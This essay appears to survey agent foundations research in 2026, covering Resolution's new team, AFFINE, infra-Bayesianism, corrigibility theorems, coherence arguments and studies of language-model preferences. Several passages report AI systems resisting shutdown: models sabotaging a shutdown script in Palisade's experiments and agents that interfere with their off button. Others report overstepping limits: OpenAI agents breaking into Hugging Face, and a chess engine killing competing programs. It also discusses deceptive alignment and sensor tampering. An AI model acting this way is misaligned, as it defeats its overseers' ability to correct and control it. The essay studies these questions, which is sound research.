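Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant, three members of MIRI's former team, had joined the nonprofit Resolution by early September 2026. They now form an agent foundations team there with Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. In June, *Import AI 461* reported the nonprofit's launch under its original name, Sequent, and its aim of finding alignment methods that justify more confidence than the AI companies' methods do (Clark, 2026). Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn.

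The new employer, Resolution, is well funded by the standards of this subject. According to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it has $108 million to start with and will get another $52 million if hiring goes well and it needs the computing power. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, found MIRI's papers unimpressive in 2016. The grant covers a portfolio of research, so it doesn't necessarily mean the funder has changed its mind. At its launch, Resolution listed agent foundations as one of three topics under game theory, which was one of its five research areas. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* put the staff at close to 30 before the team of five joined.

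In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that the team's work, like most work on AI safety, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that he generally ranks efforts to delay it higher. The team joined partly because Resolution wants to use AI to speed up research, which might help them. Gillen had worried that this would also improve AI's general abilities, and he asks readers not to treat the team's presence as an endorsement of everything Resolution does.

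He also lists ten results and ideas that the team wants to build on, of which only factored space models dates from after 2020. Either the tradition produced less in its later years, or theorists need a long time to recognise which results matter. The second explanation is at least partly true, since natural latents and condensation are only about a year old.

Arb Research, which compiles the yearly survey of alignment agendas, names a few dozen other people working on agency, concepts and games between AI systems. The main groups are:

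| Group | People | Setting | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution's team | Gillen, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant, Hänni | Salaried team in a large nonprofit | Concepts, trust between agents, foundations of game theory |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Kosoy, Appel, Gergely Szücs | Small group dependent on grants | Infra-Bayesianism and learning theory |
| Natural abstractions | Wentworth, Lorell | Independent researchers | When concepts translate between minds |
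| Dovetail | Altair and a few colleagues | Small group dependent on grants | Agent structure |
| Orthogonal | Noa Hölzer, Julia Persson | Small European nonprofit | Formal goals for a superintelligent system |
| Academics | Wyeth and Hutter; Oesterheld and Conitzer | Universities, partly AI companies | AIXI; games between AI systems |

Very few people outside Resolution have secure jobs doing this research. The theorists keep in touch mostly through the Alignment Forum and a few meetings. Carnegie Mellon University hosted a five-day conference on agent foundations in March 2025, and ILIAD, a larger conference on the mathematics of alignment, took place in Berkeley in 2024 and 2025.

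### AFFINE

The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) began as an attempt to fund several former MIRI researchers together and has become a training programme. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design*, a page in a database that copies grant records, lists AFFINE's 2025 award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund as $79,000, about enough for one researcher.

AFFINE's *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* invited newcomers to its first seminar, held in a village near Prague from 28 April to 28 May 2026. Thirty people took part, and the nineteen mentors included Demski, Kosoy, Hänni and Richard Ngo. Good mentors are scarce, so the organisers relied on participants teaching one another. Participants used an app to list the topics they could explain, and AFFINE thinks most of the learning happened in conversations between them.

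AFFINE's organisers believe that funders and training programmes reward quick, readable results, so newcomers choose easy problems, and that people first need to work out which problems are the right ones. They told participants that nobody would judge them on their output, but at first participants didn't believe this and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. This stopped once the organisers said plainly that the goal was ambitious theory and that nobody could make much headway in a month.

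A month after the seminar, participants gave it 9.1 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem. They had all chosen to spend a month there, and it is too early to know whether any of them will do good theoretical work. Some worked in governance or public communication and never intended to. The organisers at first saw this as a flaw in their selection, but now want to invite such people on purpose.

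AFFINE, a programme to train new theorists, plans a second seminar in January and a longer fellowship on a tiny budget. It asked for money to pay its three organisers the minimum wage for two months of preparation, and Manifund, a website for small charitable grants, lists a donation of $10,000. Resolution has the money to train people but says it doesn't currently plan to take on those who need a lot of mentoring, though Gillen's team hopes to take on interns and junior researchers later.

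### Borrowed words and borrowed theorems

Other AI researchers have adopted more of agent foundations' terms than its mathematical results. The best examples of these terms are "inner alignment" and "deceptive alignment". Researchers need a definition of deception to run experiments on deceptive models, but they don't need a theorem about it. A design or proof should count as using the mathematics only if it would fail if one of the results were false.

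Logical induction has seen little use outside the circle of theorists who work on agent foundations. The research that builds on it most closely, such as Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's work on bounded agents, comes from people who already worked on the same questions. Soares never expected machine-learning researchers to use it, so this isn't a failure by MIRI's own standard. But ten years of follow-up have produced little evidence that would persuade people who doubted the result's importance.

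Infra-Bayesianism has the strongest record of publication and use. Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, one of the main venues for the mathematics of machine learning. It studies learners that may give several answers at once and proves that their number of mistakes over N rounds either stays roughly constant, grows roughly like the square root of N, or can be as high as N. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) cites that paper, her research on imprecise bandits and the 2018 forum post that set out her agenda. It studies how much computation robust bandit learning takes, a question Appel and Kosoy had left aside.

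*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests the theory experimentally. It compares agents that follow Kosoy's rule with ordinary reinforcement learning agents and finds that Kosoy's agents do better in the worst case. This is a real application of the theory, but the result is unsurprising because these agents are designed to maximise worst-case performance. Their practical usefulness depends on how much performance they lose in normal conditions and whether the method works for large systems.

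Löb's theorem, which can lead an agent to take the $5 bill, can also lead programs that read each other's code to cooperate. In 2014 a group that included Christiano, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky studied FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma by searching for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and they find it. Andrew Critch later extended the result to programs that can search only for a limited time.

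Simpler methods have since made the logic less necessary. In 2019 Oesterheld described a program that cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what it does. If the opponent works the same way, each program runs the next until one happens to cooperate, after about 20 steps on average, and the rest copy it. Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs for games of this kind, and saw both cooperative and deceptive strategies. Their experiment doesn't depend on Löb's theorem, but it does depend on the idea of players who can read each other's code, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz formalised in 2004.

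Tests of language models on Newcomb-like problems draw even less on agent foundations. Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) wrote a set of questions about such problems, some with clear answers and some on which decision theorists disagree. Models' attitudes varied a lot, and the more competent models leaned towards evidential decision theory. This matters for safety because copies of one model will often interact, and models that reason this way might cooperate more easily. The finding is not evidence that models have adopted functional decision theory, which is MIRI's theory, because both theories recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The tests did not depend on MIRI's theory either, since the problem has been a standard puzzle in philosophy since 1969.

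A 2021 result is closer to applied decision theory, though it doesn't apply MIRI's theory. James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied how standard reinforcement learning methods behave in environments that respond to the agent's policy, as Newcomb's predictor does. They proved that a large class of these methods can converge only to policies whose actions look best given that the agent follows that policy. In some environments the best policy isn't one of these, so the agents can't learn it. In others they may never converge.

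Corrigibility has had the most success of MIRI's original problems. In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein and two colleagues showed that several natural ways of specifying an agent's preferences give it a reason to interfere with its own shutdown button. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, proved more general theorems of this kind and used them to find a solution. An agent that has no preference between being shut down earlier and later has no reason to spend effort on influencing the button. In 2024 he and his co-authors turned this into a training method. They reduced the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length of life, and found that simple agents in small grid worlds learned to vary the length at random while still pursuing their goals effectively within each length. Because the theorems determined what to train for, this is as clear a case of applied agent foundations as any, though in toy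 environments.

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran shutdown experiments that attracted public attention. It gave language models a series of simple tasks and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some of OpenAI's models sabotaged the shutdown script, in some cases after an explicit instruction to let it run. The experiments did not rely on any theorem, but they addressed a question that MIRI had been asking for ten years.

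## Whether the theory applies to AI built by deep learning

Agent foundations would matter more for safety if its theories described the large neural networks that AI companies build. In 2017, Daniel Dewey doubted that they would, and he quantified his doubts, which makes them easier to assess now.

### Dewey's estimate and Soares's replies

Dewey gave highly reliable agent design (HRAD) about a 25 per cent chance of applying to early advanced AI, then lowered this to about 20 per cent because so few AI researchers supported the work. The 20 per cent was his estimate of the chance that a mature HRAD would help significantly if people did relatively little other alignment research. He thought other research would probably make HRAD unnecessary, so his final estimate was about 10 per cent.

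Dewey could easily have given a lower figure. He was roughly 75 per cent confident in the main alternative, teaching AI systems to reason from human examples. If HRAD mattered only when that alternative failed, and the two were independent, the answer would be a quarter of 20 per cent, or 5 per cent. He didn't explain the difference, but he wrote that the optimism of MIRI's staff, whom he considered thoughtful, significantly raised the lowest figure he was willing to give.

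Dewey's main reason was that HRAD seeks axioms that completely describe some aspect of reasoning, and he knew of no case where anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest candidates were AIXI and Solomonoff induction. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but MIRI claimed much more for its theories. Dewey also suspected that practical approximations would lose the properties that made the theory attractive. Even if a neural network that learns to predict its inputs in some sense approximates Solomonoff induction, knowing this might not help anyone understand how the network works or when it will fail.

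Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already had, such as penalising complicated hypotheses and searching a tree of possible actions. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents. Machine-learning researchers find Bayesian justifications useful, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help them similarly.

Dewey wanted a theory that had repaired a machine. Soares set a lower standard, a theory that helped people think about machines, but logical induction hasn't met that standard either, at least among people who build AI.

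Dewey's point about the lack of supporters is weaker, and it lowered his estimate for HRAD by only five percentage points. He considered the excuse that MIRI was isolated and wrote in an unfamiliar style, but mostly rejected it because the reviewers in 2016 had described the papers accurately and some had been impressed by the one on self-trusting proof systems. Other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility, had also caught on at Stuart Russell's research centre in Berkeley. Yet Dewey accepted the same excuse for MIRI's decision theory. He was pretty sure it was a very significant step forward for philosophy, and he blamed social dynamics and poor communication for how few philosophers had taken it up. He based his confidence in the theory mainly on conversations with a very small number of philosophers.

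Dewey preferred instead to train a system to reason as people do, or in ways that people approve of. The system could then reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people would each endorse. It could also learn to check with people in unfamiliar situations. Dewey borrowed Paul Christiano's argument that the system wouldn't need a perfect model of human wishes. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to know that they don't want to be killed, and a system that knows this much will ask questions and accept correction. If a lack of theory did cause problems, Dewey expected some of them to appear first in weaker systems, except for treacherous turns, in which a system misbehaves only once it is powerful enough to succeed.

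Soares thought that methods for directing a system's thinking at the right problem would be particularly hard to improvise late in development. He compared early design mistakes to the decision, made in the early 1970s, to have the C programming language mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. That decision was still a major source of security holes decades later. He wrote that a flawed design would most likely produce a system that didn't work, or one that its developers would see was misaligned but be unable to fix in a reasonable time, rather than lead straight to catastrophe.

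Dewey asked which failures HRAD was supposed to prevent. MIRI replied that there was usually no simple match between a research problem and a failure. It did expect particular kinds of failure, such as a system that has an incentive to mislead its programmers, or one whose goal matches the intended goal only while the system is weak. It hoped that a better understanding of topics such as reasoning about actions not taken would help "in a gestalt way" with many of these at once. This is a coherent reason to do basic research, but it's nearly impossible to test in advance, because if a theorem isn't meant to prevent a particular failure, no such failure can show that it was needed.

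### Realism about rationality

Dewey and Soares also disagreed about whether good reasoning has a simple theory. Richard Ngo named the belief that it does "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*. The page's title includes "something like" because the participants in the debate never agreed on exactly what they disagreed about.

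Ngo compared intelligence to two scientific concepts, momentum and fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write down an equation for an animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body and environment. Realists about rationality think intelligence is like momentum, and they find it natural to believe that there is an ideal decision theory, that advanced AI will very likely be an agent, and that contradictory preferences are really bad even if they never lead to any harm. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, since it is messy in people, animals and neural networks.

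Ngo traced the idea to a conversation with a friend about morality. He said he could live with some contradictions in his moral views. His friend compared this to accepting that 51 is prime because it feels prime, and said the contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if his brain were scaled up enormously. Ngo answered that a much smarter mind could still be a patchwork, and that there might be no single correct way to scale him up.

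Vanessa Kosoy objected that a simple theory can cover messy objects. A general theory of planets should be simpler than a description of the Earth, and a theory of intelligence doesn't have to describe the human brain. Another commenter replied that algorithms seem to get messier as they get better, so minds might too, and gave matrix multiplication as an example. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers is very simple and takes about n³ steps. A more complicated method takes about n^2.8, and a far more complicated one takes about n^2.4. Kosoy answered that the simple method is already good enough if one only asks that the running time not grow too fast as the tables get larger.

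Both can be right, in which case there is a simple theory of adequate reasoning but not of the best reasoning. That would be awkward for agent foundations, because companies train neural networks to perform well and have little reason to care whether the result is simple, so the networks may well resemble the complicated algorithms.

Abram Demski thought the question was irrelevant. He said his own view was closer to fitness than to momentum, and that biologists had still been right to want a theory of evolution. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher then at Russell's centre, answered that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should give them to animals and observe the effects, not study what makes animals fit. He argued that people can build on a theory only if its predictions are extremely precise, because otherwise small errors accumulate with each layer. Demski replied that biologists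 had built the theory of kin selection on fitness. He also thought safety called for a different kind of confidence, like that in computer security, where people look for an argument that depends on only a few very likely assumptions instead of trying to predict exactly what attackers will do.

Shah then broke the case for MIRI's research into three claims:

1. People can learn more than they now know about ideal reasoning.
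2. This knowledge will let them build AI that they understand better.
3. It will come in time to affect real systems.

Shah accepted the first claim, partly accepted the second and rejected the third. Demski was also pessimistic about the third. He worked as if it were true because he thought the situation was hopeless otherwise, and because he believed he was best placed to help if it was true. The argument about the nature of rationality had become one about how much time was left and how badly things would go without a theory.

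Ngo and Demski did find one difference. Ngo came to think that the core question was how much the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence can tell us about the particular AI systems people are worried about. He granted that Einstein learned a lot by imagining extreme speeds, but argued that "perfect fitness" doesn't mean anything and that perfect rationality might not either. Demski replied that agent foundations had inherited perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to break it down. Logical induction, for instance, replaces a reasoner who knows all of mathematics with one that a computer could in principle run. Ngo doubted that this would achieve much if the idea of perfect rationality made no sense to begin with.

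The critic who named the problem later wrote, in a note on his own essay, that he now basically endorses something very close to the view he had criticised, and that even sociology and ethics should be treated more like physics. One person's change of mind isn't much evidence for that view.

### What coherence theorems prove

Much of the case for modelling advanced AI as an ideal agent comes from theorems about consistent choice. If someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement, a trader can swap fruit with her until she has paid three pennies and holds the fruit she started with. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey a few rules, including one that forbids such circular preferences, chooses as if she were maximising the average value of a numerical score,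 which economists call a utility function. Many people concluded that a sufficiently capable AI would have a utility function and pursue it relentlessly.

Shah attacked this conclusion in 2018 by pointing out that any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function. Let h stand for a complete history of the world, and define the function like this:

> U(h) = 1 if h is the history that the agent's own behaviour produces, and U(h) = 0 otherwise

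An agent that acts at random without any foresight then gets a perfect score. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. Shah also noted that if an AI could predict the world perfectly, it would face no gambles and the theorem would imply little more than that its choices don't go in circles, which is too weak a result to derive a catastrophe from.

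The replies mostly accepted the argument's logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument "technically sound" but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defended the weaker claim that coherence arguments give a reason to expect AI to be pushed toward such behavior. Ngo replied that a better argument for coherence wouldn't help as long as the definition of coherence fits every agent. Kosoy thought the theorems suggest how to model an AI that has goals, but don't show that an AI will have them. She added that her own theory of learning doesn't look much like utility maximisation, which she took as a sign that researchers still needed to find the right assumptions.

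Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. He thought Shah had missed the point. An AI could in theory prefer histories in which it trades fruit in circles, he argued, but training grades AI on results and would remove a habit of going in circles. He said this was why the attack succeeded and such preferences didn't distract the agents. Another commenter replied that this was a good argument but not the one in the theorem. The argument for danger has two parts, that the AI cares about outcomes and that a capable system that does so will be dangerous. The evidence for the first part comes from how companies train AI. Shah himself thinks that reinforcement learning is likely to produce systems with goals.

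The theorems can't show that the theory applies to neural networks. Whether it applies depends on what training produces, so researchers have to find out by studying trained systems.

Agent foundations researchers have meanwhile loosened the theory themselves. In 2019 John Wentworth argued that a group of agents that makes only trades every member accepts can avoid exploitation without having a single utility function, much as a market does. In 2022 Scott Garrabrant rejected one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's rules, under which a gamble can't be better than both of its possible results. His example was a couple who disagree about which city to live in and might reasonably prefer a coin toss to either city, because a toss is fair. Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI that doesn't resist shutdown also depends on the agent's preferences being incomplete. It would therefore be unfair to equate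 agent foundations today with the claim that AI will maximise a utility function.

The debate also produced a nice example of how little a general theory of goals may reveal about a particular program. A superhuman chess engine pursues victory without trying to take over the computer it runs on. One commenter explained how it might nevertheless learn to shut down other programs:

1. The engine explores possible moves and uses more memory the more widely it searches.
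2. When memory runs out, the operating system kills a program to free some, and it may not kill the engine.
3. The engine now has more memory, so it searches further and wins more often.
4. Training reinforces the habit of searching very widely early in the game.

The engine would have learned to eliminate its competitors without representing that they existed. Another commenter observed that no theorem about goals would have warned the programmer, who could have prevented the problem by capping the engine's memory.

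### What has happened since 2017

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are neural networks trained by gradient descent, the kind of AI for which Open Philanthropy's advisors had expected HRAD to help least. Dewey wrote that a large part of his 25 per cent estimate came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the machine learning of the time. That possibility has mostly been ruled out, at least for the first generation of very capable systems, so his estimate should probably be lower now.

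His search for a precedent has found little either. Thornley's training method comes closest, but it is corrigibility work, which Dewey explicitly counted as separate from HRAD. Some theorists see signs that language models learn from examples in a prompt in roughly the way Solomonoff induction would. One of them, a mathematician, admits the comparison is very loose, and Dewey had predicted that comparisons of this kind would be possible but not useful.

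Dewey's preferred alternative, learning from people, has had mixed results. He said it would be very surprising if it didn't apply to early advanced AI, and companies do train their models on human examples and judgements. But he was counting on systems whose every step of reasoning people would endorse, and companies now also train models by checking only whether the final answer is correct. This rewards models for anything that works, which is the kind of training that worries both Yudkowsky and Shah.

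Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own view, writes that MIRI's core predictions about deception, hacking and brittle proxies for the intended goals "are being borne out". That is a fair claim, but MIRI didn't need a theory of logical uncertainty to make these predictions, so it could have been right about the dangers and still wrong about which research would help.

### Do language models have coherent preferences?

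A direct way to see whether theories of ideal agents fit language models is to ask the models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They asked each question in both orders and treated the answers as probabilities. They then fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how noisy the choices about it are:

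> P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, if x has utility 1, y has utility 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had firmer preferences and contradicted themselves less. They picked outcomes in threes and checked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, while the largest models did so less than 1 per cent of the time. This supports the theorists considerably, because nobody designed these models to have a utility function, yet one described their choices better as they became more capable, as a realist about rationality would predict.

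The basic result holds in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven models and four subjects: religions, animals, countries and policies. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices correctly predicted its other choices 94.4 per cent of the time on average, and 88.9 per cent in the worst case.

Critics doubt that this shows as much as it seems to. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, note that one can fit a utility function to a fixed list of choices fairly easily, and that a real preference should extend to new cases. For example, a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from the 2025 study and had an AI model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checks by people and another AI model, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders.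 They then had models choose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed on a ladder and fixed statement if it never chose a higher step less often than a lower one. The table gives the pass rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, with and without time to reason before answering.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
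| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one in both columns, so coherence doesn't simply grow with size within this family. This is a problem for anyone who hopes the theory of ideal agents will describe AI better as it improves. But reasoning did improve coherence, which supports that hope, since a theorist would expect a system to become more consistent when it thinks for longer.

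The test is strict, as Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge. A model that chooses one step 50 per cent of the time and the next 48 per cent of the time fails, even if it gets everything else right. But the test is also lenient in one way, because a model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, since its rate of choosing them never falls. The pass rates are therefore better for comparing models than for judging how coherent any one model is.

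*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a subtler failure. If a model has a single ranking of outcomes, and the same kind of random noise affects every choice, its choices must satisfy this condition:

> if P(A over B) ≥ ½ and P(B over C) ≥ ½, then P(A over C) is at least as large as both

If a model's choices came from a single ranking with uniform noise, a model that picked A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time would pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. Violations of this rule were larger than chance could explain in every model and dataset tested, including a dataset of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, so no such ranking fits.

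This is consistent with the low rate of circular preferences in the 2025 study, because a model that picks A over C only 60 per cent of the time breaks the condition but its favourites still form a consistent order. It doesn't quite refute the formula of Mazeika and colleagues, because they allow some outcomes to be noisier than others. If C is very noisy and the other two are not, then under their formula a model can choose A over B almost always and A over C only slightly more than half the time. But the title of the 2026 paper gives a simpler explanation, that a model has several rankings and its choices mix them.

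If that's right, Ngo's original picture of a messy mind fits language models better than the picture of an agent with one utility function. That would count against the older theory, which assumes a single agent with a single goal. It would count much less against Wentworth's committees or research on agents made of smaller agents, both of which assume that one system can contain several sets of preferences.

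In all of these experiments, models choose between sentences, and an AI that ranks sentences consistently might still do nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses the fitted rankings in experiments on behaviour and reports "A Utility-Behavior Gap" in its subtitle. Such a gap weakens the claim that these utilities are the models' goals, but it doesn't show that the models have no goals. Yudkowsky's argument is about what training on results does to an agent carrying out a long task, and asking models to choose between sentences can't settle that.

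## Whether the share has fallen too far

Someone can doubt that theories of ideal agents will ever help align a neural network and still think too few people work on them. An approach with a 5 per cent chance of success may deserve more than 1 per cent of the effort. One donor reasoned this way when he first gave money to MIRI in late 2016. His opinion of MIRI's approach had hardly changed, but other groups were quickly building a field of safety research tied to mainstream AI. MIRI's work was therefore becoming a much smaller share of the total, and he thought extra money for it would do more good than before.

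### A toy allocation

The donor's argument assumes diminishing returns. The first researchers on a problem find the easiest insights, so one more person adds most where few people work. A toy model shows how far this goes. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose N researchers split between theory (n₁ people) and alignment research on machine-learning systems (n₂ people), and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each approach works. Let the value of the field's research be:

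> V = p₁ log n₁ + p₂ log n₂, where n₁ + n₂ = N

One more theorist adds about p₁/n₁, and one more machine-learning researcher adds about p₂/n₂. If one of these is larger, moving somebody across raises V, so at the best split they are equal. That makes staff proportional to the chances:

> n₁ / N = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

If staff should be divided in proportion to each approach's chance of success, and machine-learning research has a 70 per cent chance and theory 10 per cent, then theory should get 12.5 per cent of the staff (10/80). Daniel Dewey gave MIRI's agenda roughly a 10 per cent chance in 2017. If theory's chance is only 1 per cent, it should get 1.4 per cent (1/71).

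In 2024, agent foundations in the broad sense made up perhaps 2 to 5 per cent of the field, not counting post-training teams. In this model, that share is right if theory has a chance of between 1.4 and 3.7 per cent. In a field of 1,000 people with 25 theorists, adding a theorist is worth about five and a half times as much as adding a machine-learning researcher if theory has a 10 per cent chance, and a little over half as much if it has a 1 per cent chance. People who agree on how neglected theory is can therefore still disagree about the right share, because some put the chance nearer 10 per cent and others nearer 1 per cent, and nobody knows how to measure it.

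The mistake, if there is one, also appears moderate in the model. Even with a 10 per cent chance for theory, going from 25 theorists to the ideal 125 adds only as much value as making the whole field 11 per cent bigger, which takes about seven months at a growth rate of 20 per cent a year.

One assumption is rigged in theory's favour. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula never leaves an agenda empty, however hopeless it is. A more realistic version has a minimum useful team size m. Below m, theory achieves nothing, and above it, theory's value is p₁ log(n₁/m). The best split stays the same as long as theory is worth staffing at all, but now it may not be. The theorists have to add more than machine-learning research loses by giving them up. With 1,000 people and a 70 per cent chance for machine learning, the results are:

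| Chance that theory works | Best share | Best number of theorists | Largest minimum team size at which theory is worth staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% | 125 | 49 |
| 5% | 6.7% | 67 | 25 |
| 2% | 2.8% | 28 | 10 |
| 1% | 1.4% | 14 | 5 |

If theory has a 10 per cent chance but needs at least 60 people to make any progress, the best number of theorists drops from 125 to none. A minimum team size therefore makes funding theory an all-or-nothing choice, and the worst option is to fund a team just below that size.

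It's unclear whether theory has such a minimum. Most of today's groups have between two and five people. One supporter of theory has observed that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack": each skilled newcomer with real vision starts a new direction instead of speeding up an existing one. If so, the minimum may be a single person, and small groups are no problem. But then hiring more theorists would mainly add separate attempts, without making any one of them finish sooner.

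### Searching under the streetlight

Neglect is a better argument for theory if people neglect it for bad reasons. John Wentworth, the natural abstractions researcher, thinks they do. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, his December 2024 post-mortem for the field, he argues that most alignment researchers work on problems because they are easy, whether or not solving them would help humanity survive. He compares them to the drunk in the joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

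His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary graduates. Alice spends a few months on how to make an AI reveal what it knows, comes to understand why this is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. He produces toy results that people can look at, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, although nobody can easily measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely.

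He thinks selection also happens at companies. If a chief executive wants to win the race to advanced AI, and one expert says racing is incompatible with safety while another's views leave some room for racing, the executive will make the second expert's views company policy.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. His third character, Carol, works on the same problem as Alice and notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to start, and turns back to something easier. She later justifies this, for example by saying that future AI systems will handle the hard part. Wentworth thinks people with about the technical skill of a physics postdoc do see a way to start, and he wants the field to recruit them and let them form a largely separate community.

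This explains how a field could drift to the wrong problems but, as Wentworth acknowledges, it isn't evidence that this one did. He takes the drift as given, links to other essays for the case against particular agendas, and allows that the easy problems might be the right ones. In a later review, one reader argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "actually correct prioritization by tractability", and that he had misjudged the technical background of trainees in the MATS programme. Another reader found the description insightful but thought people could do great alignment research by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem directly.

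A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* drew a parallel with language researchers who insisted for years that neural networks merely imitated the surface of language, so making them bigger was no progress towards intelligence. Those researchers were also sure they knew which problem was central. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and hardly anyone noticed the first major paper on how performance improves with scale. Wentworth replied that one can often tell that work isn't progress by asking whether it would still matter once people had solved the rest of the problem. But the two agreed about interpretability, which Wentworth thought was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if given about ten times as long as the field seemed to have.

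That is a large exception, because hundreds of people work on interpretability. He also denies that only theorists can make progress. He is therefore arguing for work on harder problems, whether in agent foundations or elsewhere.

The discussion produced some evidence that people neglect theory for poor reasons. A researcher whom MIRI had once supported wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that every approach of this kind was doomed. MIRI's extreme pessimism also led people to reason that they were doomed anyway if MIRI was right, so they might as well assume it was wrong. If newcomers avoided theory because of one organisation's pessimism, the small number of theorists is weaker evidence about theory's merits than it would be if hundreds of people had examined it and rejected it. Still, Open Philanthropy's advisors did examine it, and most were unconvinced.

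### Little money, scarce people

Theorists need few computers and no engineers. Doubling the publicly announced funding for agent foundations in 2023–4 would have cost less than 1 per cent of what the whole field received. One defender of mathematical safety research argues that it also takes little away from other work, because safety research on language models isn't short of money and most people suited to mathematics are less suited to experiments on deep learning. He also argues that mathematical research is among the least likely to speed up AI itself. One reader replied that he had kept several of his own ideas private for over a year because they seemed useful for building more capable systems.

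Agent foundations probably competes with other alignment research for people as well as money. When Sequent, the nonprofit now called Resolution, launched in June 2026, it said that a shortage of experienced researchers limited how fast funders could spend money on alignment, and that its own hiring might make the shortage worse. One of its founders, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to study how neural networks learn. Others who could do agent foundations could presumably switch to such work too.

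AI-assisted theory isn't cheap either. Sequent wanted to raise $100–150 million at first and expected most of its impact to come from automated research, which uses a lot of computing power.

### Slow work under a deadline

The main argument for cutting slow research is that it may not finish before superintelligence arrives. MIRI cited this deadline when it gave up on its 2017 programme and again when it parted with its agent foundations team. The argument applies however neglected the research is, because a theory that arrives after superintelligence would be too late to help.

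The argument from short timelines is decisive only for someone who is sure when advanced AI will arrive. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, recommends weighing each arrival scenario by its probability and by how much one's work would achieve in it. Suppose, only for illustration, that there is a 60 per cent chance that AI comes too soon for theory to matter, and that otherwise theory has a 10 per cent chance of working. Theory's overall chance of working is then 4 per cent, and its best share in the toy model is 5.4 per cent. The risk of early arrival more than halves the best share but leaves it above most estimates of the present one. The best share would be lower if work also matters more when AI comes soon, as Paul Christiano argued in 2016.

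Theorists may also have more time than it seems. David Manheim has argued that AI roughly as capable as people could arrive soon while superintelligence takes much longer, and that aligning the first wouldn't necessarily solve the problem for the second. If so, theorists could use the years in between to work on aligning superintelligence.

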